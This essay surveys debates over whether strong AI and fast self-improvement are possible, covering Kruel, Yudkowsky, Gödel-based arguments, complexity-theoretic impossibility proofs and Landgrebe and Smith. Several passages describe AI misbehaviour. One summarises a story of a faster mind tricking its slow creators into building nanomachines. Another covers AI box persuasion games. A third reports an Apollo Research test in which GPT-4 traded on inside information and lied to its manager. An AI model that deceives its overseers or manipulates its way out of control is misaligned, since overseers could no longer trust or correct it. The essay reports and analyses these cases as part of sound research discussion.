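In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel (2012) listed five premises that had to be true for foom to happen: fast self-improvement had to be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of building AGI, and people had to develop AGI quickly. The probability of foom is the probability that all five are true. He added four more premises that had to be true for the institute to be a good charity.

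Lists like this can make a claim look less likely than it is. Someone who gives each of the five premises a probability of 80% and multiplies them gets 33%. But the third premise implies the first two, since whatever is feasible is possible, so only the last three should be multiplied, which gives 51%. Each probability should also be conditional on the earlier premises, since people who develop AGI quickly may be more likely to build the kind that improves itself fast.

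The distinction between the premises is still useful. Kruel illustrates it with antimatter. Half a gram would make a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and physicists know how to produce antimatter, but at the rate he cites, producing that much would take two billion years.

He also pointed out that a donor could believe in foom and still have no reason to support the institute, because the money might do more good elsewhere. If unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping people out and some other danger has a 10% chance, a donation does more good spent on the other danger if it is more than six times as likely to solve that problem as to solve the AI problem.

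Some members replied that Kruel should read the Sequences first. Kruel had read perhaps thirty of the essays and thought the rest would take him half a year. One member thought it unfair to tell atheists that they may not argue until they have read every theologian since Augustine, but fair for a neurosurgeon to dismiss a critic who knows no medicine. He wasn't sure which case this was. He said that the Sequences had changed his own mind about AI, but when he looked through the list, he was surprised to find no essays that seemed to argue for it directly.

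That admission matters for the burden of proof because someone who cannot say which of several hundred essays contains the argument has not yet presented it, however good the essays are. By comparison, a surgeon who says that the evidence is in the literature can name the trials.

Kruel also cited a survey in which 38.5% of the forum's members had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% considered unfriendly AI the most fearsome threat to humanity's existence. So at most 43% of those readers could have held that view. This argument was weak because, as another member pointed out, someone can rank a different danger first and still take AI seriously.

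### Thinking time and waiting time

Kruel's best objection concerned the speed of discovery. He asked readers to imagine all of ancient Babylon running much faster. It would make some discoveries sooner, but it is unclear how much sooner if many of them depend on experiments that nobody can hurry, such as growing a cell culture or tracking a planet's motion.

A formula that computer engineers use for a similar problem makes the point exact. If a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for the world, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then

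overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

If 10% of a project's time goes to work that faster thinking can't shorten, a millionfold increase in thinking speed makes the project only about ten times faster. A ten-year research programme would still take about a year.

However, the share need not stay the same, because a faster thinker can plan experiments more carefully, run many of them at once and learn more from each result. The dispute is therefore about how much a good reasoner can learn from a given amount of data. One member referred Kruel's supporters to a story on that subject.

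### A message from slow aliens

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as gifted as Einstein are one in a thousand. The story goes as follows:

1. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim that is visible only from Earth. After about seven weeks they stop, having sent 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.
2. Years of analysis leave two main theories. One is that the bits are a picture of a world with five dimensions. The other is that they encode a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules.
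3. Ten years later a second picture arrives. It fits the five-dimensional theory and contradicts the main versions of the other. A third picture forces a major revision of the physics that people have worked out, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.
4. Humanity concludes that it is living in a simulation run by rather dim aliens, who think so slowly that half a billion human years pass in three of their days.
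5. People persuade the aliens to give them internet access, work out the aliens' version of protein folding, and trick one alien into mixing some vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, and the aliens never suspect anything.

The humans in the story stand for an AI and the aliens for us. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that people, Einstein included, draw far fewer conclusions from their observations than they could. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not yet as its favourite theory. Three frames are the fewest that reveal an acceleration.

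At thirty frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, which over that distance is less than the width of an atom. No webcam could detect the difference, so the likelihood ratio between the two theories is almost exactly 1. Yudkowsky says that a bit of data carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. The reasoner could have thought of Einstein's theory, but would need other observations, such as the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, to know it was better than Newton's.

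The story supports Kruel on this point. After years of work, the cleverest people on Earth had two theories left, and they had to wait ten years for a new picture before they could choose between them.

Yudkowsky appeals to Solomonoff induction to show how much the data could reveal. This ideal method considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight. No real machine can carry it out, because it requires infinite computing power. It shows that the upper limit on inference is very high, but not how close to that limit anyone can get.

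The ending needs several further premises. The aliens' society has to include mail-order laboratories and somebody willing to mix strange vials, and humanity has to pursue one secret plan for half a billion years. Most importantly, humanity's first machine has to work without a trial version. The humans in the story think about sixty billion times faster than the aliens, but that speed guarantees none of these premises. If Norton is right that a thought experiment is only as good as its premises, the story makes a good case that a fast reasoner could infer a lot of physics from little data, but a poor case that it could take over a world in three days.

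### Whether an imagined case is evidence

In May 2015 Mark Friedenbach, who ran a reading group on the Sequences, announced that he was leaving the forum. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, Friedenbach (2015) complained that the essays on AI and quantum physics drew definite conclusions from thought experiments alone. He contrasted this with research on asteroids. When scientists realised that an impact could be disastrous, they built telescopes to find asteroids' orbits, collected meteorites to learn what asteroids were made of, and fired projectiles to measure the damage. He wanted similar research on AI.

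When a commenter mentioned Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, Friedenbach denied that they tested anything. In these games, one person plays an AI confined to a computer and tries to persuade another, by typed messages, to release it. Yudkowsky won three of his first five games. The results are decent evidence that people can be persuaded to give in after promising not to, but they don't show how an actual machine would behave or what other safeguards its builders might use.

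Friedenbach refined his objection in the discussion, accepting that a thought experiment can reveal that someone's beliefs are inconsistent or that they have overlooked known data. If it does neither, he argued, they should look for a real test, and if there is none, they should act as if they don't know the answer. They should not become more confident, because "thought experiments are not evidence".

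One commenter replied that "Elevating hypotheses for consideration is updating", meaning that nobody can pick out a theory as worth testing without first judging it more likely than countless others. Another gave an example in which the odds against a hypothesis start at 9,999,999 to 1, reasoning brings them down to 99 to 1, and an experiment then makes them 99 to 1 in favour. Reasoning changes the odds by a factor of about 100,000, and the experiment by only about 10,000.

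The example assumes that the reasoning was good. Most theories that clever people think of are wrong, and reasoning that picks out wrong theories as often as right ones should not change the odds that a theory is true. Several commenters brought up Einstein, who must have had some method, since he could hardly have hit on relativity by chance. One reply suggested that people other than Einstein should heavily discount their own untested theories until they have a record of successful predictions. That seems right, and such a record makes it possible to check the value of a person's thought experiments.

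Arguments can also change what people should believe without any new observation. A commenter asked whether 3,339,799 is prime. Someone with no idea might say 50%, but primes become rarer as numbers grow, and only about 7% of numbers this size are prime. Checking that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 raises the probability to about 25%. Friedenbach answered that mathematics is unique, and that questions about the real world need evidence from outside our heads.

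Claims that strong AI is achievable need evidence, but it can be evidence for the premises that support them. If two premises together imply a conclusion, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If the premises are 99% and 97% certain, the conclusion is at least 96% certain, even if nobody has tested it directly.

Astronomy provides a success and a failure of this kind. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's well-tested theory and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. In 1859 he explained the drift in Mercury's orbit by proposing more unseen matter near the Sun. Astronomers searched for a planet there for decades and found nothing, because Newton's theory is slightly wrong so close to the Sun. Before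 the searches, the two arguments looked about equally good. Another commenter quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who for this reason said, after giving a beautiful argument about energy, that it was still necessary to check.

Friedenbach was therefore wrong to deny thought experiments any weight, but right that several of the forum's conclusions rested on untested premises. Those conclusions aren't false or even unlikely just because their premises are untested, a point Friedenbach sometimes overlooked. He called it "nonsense" to say that people could not predict a superintelligence, and asserted that human reasoning is in principle fully general, citing only science's success so far. Kruel was more careful when he wrote that "We just don't know" whether intelligence runs into diminishing returns.

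### Claims that real systems can now test

In 2015 hardly any of this was open to experiment, because the machines in question did not exist. Some of it is now.

Researchers can test how much physics a program infers from observations. In 2020, a program called AI Feynman recovered all 100 formulas that its developers had chosen from Feynman's lectures, using tables of numbers. But people had already decided which quantities to include in the tables, which is much of the work of discovery. In 2025, a group at Harvard and MIT trained a model, of the same general type as a language model, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very well. When the group trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical formula instead of Newton's law, and the formula was different for each sample of solar systems. A system can therefore predict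 well without having found the underlying law, although this was one small model and others may do better.

DeepMind's programs offer evidence about how long AI has to wait for experimental data. AlphaZero needed only about four hours of practice to overtake the conventional chess program it was compared with, because the rules of chess are completely known and the computer could play against itself as fast as it could calculate. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. Yudkowsky's guess that computation could largely solve protein folding was a good one, but in this case the computation depended on decades of experiments, as Kruel would have expected.

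Later evidence counts against one of Kruel's own claims, that a machine could not hide a plan from its makers because a program open to inspection cannot lie. Engineers can inspect every number in a language model, but they cannot yet read its plans from them. In 2023 the British firm Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company whose managers had forbidden insider trading. Under pressure to make money, it traded on an inside tip and then gave its manager a false explanation. The researchers caught it because they had let it write out its reasoning where the manager supposedly could not see it.

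## Proofs of impossibility from logic and complexity theory

The LessWrong arguments were probabilistic, so either side could always ask for more evidence. A proof that strong AI is impossible would meet the burden that Lycan's rule places on anyone who asserts an impossibility, and it would end the discussion. Mathematicians, for example, can ignore new attempts to square the circle with ruler and compass because Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that no such construction exists.

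However, an impossibility proof applies only to the problem it defines. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. Some angles, such as a right angle, are still easy to divide with those tools, and a much older method, attributed to Archimedes, divides any angle if the ruler has two marks on it. Anyone who offers an impossibility proof about AI therefore has to show that the formal problem matches the one engineers face.

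### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Turing had replied briefly in 1950 to an objection based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned the objection into a full argument in a 1961 article, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, and Roger Penrose defended versions of it in books published in 1989 and 1994. The argument concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so precise that a machine can check any proof. It runs as follows:

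1. A machine that prints the mathematical statements it can prove corresponds to some formal system, F.
2. If F includes basic arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence of arithmetic, G, which is true exactly when F cannot prove G.
3. Suppose that F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. If F proved G, a proof of G would exist. Checking a proof is a routine calculation that F can reproduce, so F would also prove that the proof exists, which amounts to the denial of G. F would then be inconsistent after all, so F cannot prove G.
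4. G is therefore true, and a person who follows this reasoning can see that it is.
5. The person can do something the machine cannot. The same reasoning works against any machine, so no machine is the equal of a human mind.

The mistake is in the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, the person has to know that F is consistent. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960, before Lucas's article came out.

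Mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But to match a human mathematician, F would have to capture everything the mathematician could ever accept as proved, and it might be as complicated as a brain. Nobody could tell by looking at such a system whether it was consistent. Experts have been wrong about far simpler systems. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms. In 1902, when Frege's second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him and showed that the axioms led to a contradiction.

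Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people are selective about what they believe, so a machine that resembles a mind must be consistent. But Frege was selective and still held inconsistent beliefs until somebody pointed this out. A machine could also print a false statement, detect the contradiction and withdraw the statement. Gödel's theorem does not stop a machine that makes mistakes from printing G. Turing had said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

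In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence that poses the same problem for Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but this does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. He allowed that a machine might match human mathematical intuition, although nobody could prove that it did. Believers in strong AI need logic only to allow this possibility. To rule it out, Lucas and Penrose would have had to show that people can recognise the consistency of any system that matches their own abilities, and neither did.

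### Dr. Ingenia's task

A more recent attempt uses computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create a system with human-like or human-level cognition. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, which makes such a system possible in principle. They direct their conclusion about practical feasibility at companies that call AGI inevitable.

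They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce a human-like program by machine learning, and they define the task, which they call AI-by-Learning, in four parts:

- **The data.** Dr. Ingenia draws samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in that situation. The samples contain no errors.
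- **The output.** Dr. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than a limit K, for an algorithm A that takes a situation and returns a behaviour. K represents the memory available for the program.
- **The standard.** Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that people might show in situation *s*. A random choice is then human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. The algorithm's probability of a human-like choice must be at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(*n*), and the method must find such an algorithm with probability at least δ(*n*). Both ε and δ may be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.
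- **The time limit.** The number of steps that the method takes may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

The standard is very low. Suppose a situation takes *n* = 1,000 bits to describe, only two behaviours are possible, one of them is human-like, and ε and δ both equal 1/*n*. A method would meet the standard if one attempt in a thousand produced a program that was right 50.1% of the time.

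The standard is set low to rule out the usual way around a hard problem, which is to accept an imperfect answer. No known method quickly finds the shortest delivery route through every list of towns, but firms routinely plan routes that are close to the shortest. If van Rooij and colleagues are right, Dr. Ingenia cannot get around the difficulty this way, because even a very poor imitation of human behaviour is out of reach.

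### What intractable means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*³, and intractable if no method does. For an input of size 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2^*n* steps would take it about 40 trillion years.

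For many problems, there is strong indirect evidence, but no proof, that a fast method is impossible. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. One example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of *n* statements meets a given list of conditions. Checking one choice is easy, but there are 2^*n* choices. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, and decades of work have produced no method that is fast on every case.

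Van Rooij and colleagues use a version of a hard problem from Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 paper *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which settled a question open for about three decades. They call their version Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to decide which of two cases holds for a set of samples, each a string of *n* bits labelled 0 or 1, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either an efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

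Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. His proof uses randomised reductions, so a fast method for this problem would give a fast randomised method, with a small chance of error, for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so any result that rests on Hirahara's theorem depends on that assumption.

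Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to the method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, with K equal to *k*.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect short program exists, the method will almost certainly find one that beats chance. If none exists, nothing that the method produces can beat chance by a noticeable amount. The best score therefore shows which case is true.
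5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, given the assumption about NP.

Repetition makes up for the low standard. If the method works once in a thousand attempts, there is only a 0.7% chance that 5,000 attempts will all fail, and a hundred million fresh samples are more than enough to tell 50.1% from 50%.

In what they call the Ingenia Theorem, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning, as they formally define it, is intractable. They infer that machine learning is "astronomically unlikely" to produce anything like a human mind within the next few decades, and that existing systems are "decoys". The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that AGI with human-level cognition is "impossible" and that there will never be enough computing power to create it by machine learning.

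Even if the formal problem were the right one, the theorem would not support a forecast for the next few decades. It describes how the computation required grows as situations become more complex, and van Rooij and colleagues agree that simple situations may be manageable. The theorem does not establish how complex a situation must be before the computation becomes impractical.

Their claim that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard is also hard to believe. Suppose that a behaviour is a written reply of 500 characters. On the estimates used earlier for Block's lookup table, only about one string in 10^588 of that length is sensible English, so a random choice is practically certain to be gibberish. A language model that replied appropriately only once in a hundred times would do vastly better than chance. This does not contradict a theorem about growth, but it suggests either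 that conversation is still small enough to be manageable or that human behaviour is not one of the hard cases.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that current systems often look impressive, but argue that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests expose errors that people would not make, but a system can make many such errors and still do far better than chance.

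### One name for two distributions

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a flaw in the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The second step of the proof applies a method for learning human behaviour to the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people, so a method that learns human behaviour very well might fail completely on them.

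Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, tests the proof by applying it to other learning problems. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so "human behaviour" could be replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to train and test image recognition. The proof would then show that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same substitution would work for judging whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. That is easy to learn, so an argument implying that it is intractable must contain an error.

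The theorem is still true if AI-by-Learning means learning from *any* efficiently sampled distribution, and Guerzhoy says the paper's appendix defines it that way. But then the theorem shows only that some rules are too hard to learn from examples. Computer scientists have known this since 1984, when Leslie Valiant pointed out that it follows from standard assumptions about cryptography.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose that each situation is a string of 128 random bits and each behaviour is yes or no. Two people answer as follows:

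- Alice always looks at one particular bit and says yes if it is 1. The learner knows that she does this but not which bit she uses.
- Bob encrypts the string with a secret 128-bit key, using a good modern cipher, and says yes if the last bit of the result is 1.

Alice and Bob both produce their answers efficiently, and a short program could reproduce either perfectly. To learn Alice's rule, the learner starts with 128 candidates, and each example eliminates about half of the wrong ones. After fifteen examples, the chance that any wrong candidate is left is about 0.4%. For Bob's rule, nobody knows a method much better than trying keys, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them. At a billion billion keys a second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years.

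No fast method can learn every rule of this kind, because none can learn Bob's. This worst-case result does not prevent a fast method from learning Alice's. To prove that machine learning cannot capture human behaviour, one would have to show that people in general are more like Bob than Alice.

Guerzhoy makes the same point with SAT. The general problem is NP-hard, but it becomes easy if every condition mentions only two statements. Suppose a host must invite Ann or Bill, and cannot invite both Bill and Carol. If the host leaves Ann out, Bill must come, so Carol cannot. The host can follow such chains of forced choices quickly, even when the guest list is long. The hardness of SAT in general therefore does not show that a particular SAT problem is hard. A proof of that must examine the problem's structure.

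Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves nearly always follow the rules, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. This structure rules out most of the distributions covered by the theorem, though it does not prove that a machine can learn the rest of human behaviour.

There is also a technical reason why the proof needs so many distributions. If human behaviour were the only target, the problem would not be intractable in the technical sense. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program reproduces human behaviour, and a method that ignored the samples and printed that program would be fast. Nobody knows how to write such a method, and NP-hardness does not measure how hard it is for engineers to discover one.

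### Programs shorter than their input

The proof also depends on the limit K in a way that makes its hard cases unlike anything an AI company faces. Hirahara remarks that finding some program that fits the data in these cases is easy, since it takes only Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit.

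Gaussian elimination finds a program that adds certain bits of the input and reports whether the total is odd or even. Listing which of the *n* bits to add takes about *n* bits, plus a short fixed set of instructions. So Hirahara's cases can be hard only when the learner's program must be shorter than, or barely as long as, the description of a single situation. Real AI systems are far larger than such a description. LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up about 6.5 trillion bits, while a situation described in a million words of plain text takes up about 50 million. Dr. Ingenia could solve all of Hirahara's cases by algebra if programs of that size were allowed.

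A different proof could avoid this problem by using ciphers like Bob's, which remain hard to learn even if the learner is allowed to write a much longer program. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no fast method can distinguish from random ones, is by definition unlearnable in polynomial time. But this approach assumes that secure cryptography exists, which is a stronger assumption than the one about NP. It would also leave open whether people behave like ciphers.

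### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks a proof of this kind faces several barriers. The first is defining human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it. "What people do" is not a mathematical object, and a definition that leaves out most of the structure of human behaviour will make the learning problem harder than it is.

For the same reason, he rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than an engineer's by supplying perfect data and setting a low standard, but harder by requiring a method that works on every efficiently sampled distribution. They did not show that the task is easier overall.

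The proof might be repaired by arguing that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including Bob's cipher, so records of human behaviour would include answers that no machine could learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that those answers would have to matter to whether a machine is human-like. If somebody encrypts a message with a secret key and the training data leave out the key, no learner can predict the result, but neither can another person, so the failure would not make a machine less human-like. If the data include the intermediate steps, the task may become easier.

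Such cases would also have to be very common to support the theorem. If ciphers came up in 1% of situations, a program that had learned the other 99% would still do far better than chance.

Another barrier to such proofs is that real learners have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Averaged over every possible problem, no learner does better than any other, but a bias that suits a particular problem can make that problem much easier to learn. The neural network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited the structure of photographs. A proof that machines cannot learn human behaviour would have to show that engineers could not find a bias that suits it. Guerzhoy concedes that they may never find one.

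The way children learn suggests that a suitable bias exists. A child learns language and manners from a few years of examples, using a brain that evolution has adapted to the task. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then the child is using a computational method that learns to behave like a person in a reasonable time. Like the brain in Chalmers's argument, the child is evidence that such a method exists, but not that engineers can discover it.

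Even if the proof were repaired, it would not rule out other routes to AGI. Dr. Ingenia learns only from samples of behaviour, while whole brain emulation would copy the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Human-level ability also does not require human-like behaviour. AlphaZero became far better at chess than any person without studying human games. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" together, but an AGI, as the term is commonly used, only has to match people's abilities and may behave differently.

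Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a detailed answer to Guerzhoy, and van Rooij has continued to cite the theorem as an established result. The closest thing to an answer is a point Guerzhoy attributes to both the paper and van Rooij, that the proof uses only distributions a computer can sample efficiently, not arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes too little. Bob's answers meet it, and so would a source of sentences no human would produce.

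Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is achievable. He writes that nobody has proved human behaviour to be learnable either, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. Their complaint that companies treat what is possible in principle as feasible in practice is also fair, and it needs no theorem to support it.

He adds that whether learning from experience works depends on the universe we live in, so an argument that it cannot work here must include evidence about this universe. For human behaviour, the argument needs evidence about people and their surroundings, such as evidence that both are non-ergodic, meaning roughly that even a very long record of the past is not a reliable sample of the future.

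## Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Guerzhoy's demand for evidence about people and their surroundings describes what Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, set out to provide. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. A second edition followed in 2025. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) reports that they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Their argument has four steps:

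1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely the human body and nervous system in their surroundings.
2. Nobody can make a mathematical model of such a system that is good enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore, no computer can have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, such as clocks, whose behaviour can be captured in equations. A complex system, such as the weather, takes in energy from outside, its parts and boundaries change over time, and small differences in its state can grow into large ones. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith call a weather forecast a partial emulation of the weather, and say that computers can at best emulate people in the same partial way.

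Landgrebe and Smith claim that the models needed for strong AI are unavailable. Their argument is about ability, unlike Searle's, and they do not credit people with a special insight into logic, as Lucas does. They are materialists, who think that the mind is entirely physical.

Landgrebe and Smith call a model "adequate" if it is good enough for a stated purpose, so a system can have an adequate model for one purpose and not for another. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, points out that NASA has hit an asteroid 160 metres wide at a distance of 7 million miles, although the equations for several bodies that attract one another have no general exact solution. NASA could not use the same equations to predict where the asteroid will be in a hundred million years. For AGI, the purpose stated in their book, as quoted in Astral Codex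 Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), is to cope with the problems of the human world about as well as people do.

### The gamble that ruins most players

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one die rolled 6,000 times and 6,000 dice rolled once each will both average about 3.5.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor across many players is

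(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a player who goes on for a long time will win about half the rounds and lose the other half, so the typical factor per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.95

which is a loss of about 5% a round.

After two rounds, a player who starts with £100 is equally likely to have £225 (two wins), £90 (a win, then a loss), £90 (a loss, then a win) or £36 (two losses). The average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few players with enormous winnings pull the average up to about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50p and only 14% of players are ahead.

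### From the gamble to learning from data

Machine learning also relies on averages. Developers measure a program's average error on a set of examples and use it to estimate how often the program will go wrong later. The estimate is reliable if the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so later cases will always include some that the examples did not cover. They conclude that good results in training do not guarantee good results later. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam, and makes mistakes when spammers change their methods.

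But a non-ergodic process can have fixed rules. Suppose a bag holds a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and someone draws one and tosses it forever. Across many draws, half the tosses come up heads, but in any one series either all of them do or none do, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anyone who has seen one toss can predict all the others. The gamble is also easy to learn because its odds never change. An observer who records 1,000 rounds can estimate the chance of a win to within about three percentage points.

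Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems. But they also say that ergodicity "lies at the heart of" their argument, and the coin example shows that a lack of ergodicity does not by itself prevent learning. Their argument must therefore rely on the other features of complex systems, above all that these systems keep producing new kinds of situation.

New situations are a problem for machine learning, but a program may still work without a guarantee that the patterns it has learned will apply. Email companies, for example, retrain their filters when spam changes. People have no guarantee either. Doctors who treated the first Covid patients in early 2020 had never seen the disease, but much of their experience with other lung infections still applied. If some of what people learn from the past remains useful in new situations, the past contains patterns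 that a machine might also learn. Landgrebe and Smith reply that brains respond to new situations "without any preparation". This is hard to accept, since newborn babies have had the least preparation and can cope with very few situations.

### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

One objection to the book comes from physics. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed what is now called the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a simple kind of computer can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about nature, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch showed that an ordinary computer cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, and described a quantum computer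 that could.

If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in theory simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to this argument.

Their first answer is that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. This is correct, and it means nobody can use the principle to prove that AGI is possible. But the principle may still be true, so its lack of proof doesn't support the claim that AGI is impossible.

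Landgrebe and Smith also argue that nobody could obtain the necessary equations or measure the brain's starting state, which involves about 10^26 particles. Storing a single byte for each particle would fill a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives. This is an overwhelming objection to copying a living brain exactly, but a much weaker one to achieving human-level intelligence, which cannot depend on the exact state of every particle. Most people with a mild fever can still do arithmetic, even though the fever alters the motion of all the molecules in the brain.

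This answer also changes their claim to one about practical feasibility. They write that they do not consider the behaviour of a complex system uncomputable "once known", and that their view is compatible with a brain being simulable in principle. In the book, however, they write that the problem has no solution "for a priori reasons of mathematics". A perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy no matter how much its builder knew, whereas on this account a brain simulation fails because its builder does not know enough.

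Landgrebe and Smith's last answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. That is true, but real brains can't predict it either. If a simulated electrician, given a body and senses, repaired faulty wiring as well as the original, its inability to forecast the economy would not count against it, and it would do what the book's definition of AGI requires.

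### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

The argument depends most on the assumption that an intelligent machine needs a good model of a brain or of the world around it. In the earlier *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Simon (2023) distinguished copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. Meteorologists cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, an AGI would not have to make the same choices as any particular person. Simon later compared the demand for a perfect copy to insisting that 1980s drum machines could not make music because they could not reproduce a human drummer's timing.

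He also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument suggests. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People cope with such systems only in the sense that they get by with rough rules, which a computer can follow too.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they argued from coping in the way Simon describes, and say that he wrongly thinks of the brain as a computer. But if brains cope without modelling their surroundings, then coping does not require such a model, and a machine may not need one either. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no computer can do whatever brains do instead of modelling. They think no computer can because nobody can model the brain, which leads back to the question of how good a model has to be.

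The third step of their argument, that a computer can only run mathematical models, is true in a sense, since every program follows exact rules. But programmers need not start with a model of the intelligence they want. Developers of a neural network write down a training procedure and often cannot predict what the network will learn. Simon adds that training has several features of complex systems. For example, it is non-ergodic, because a network can enter a region of possible settings and never leave it. Landgrebe and Smith object that imitating some of the output of a complex system does not make a computer a complex system. That may be true, but their definition of AGI concerns how well a machine copes, which people judge by its output.

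### Rapaport's two senses of "cannot"

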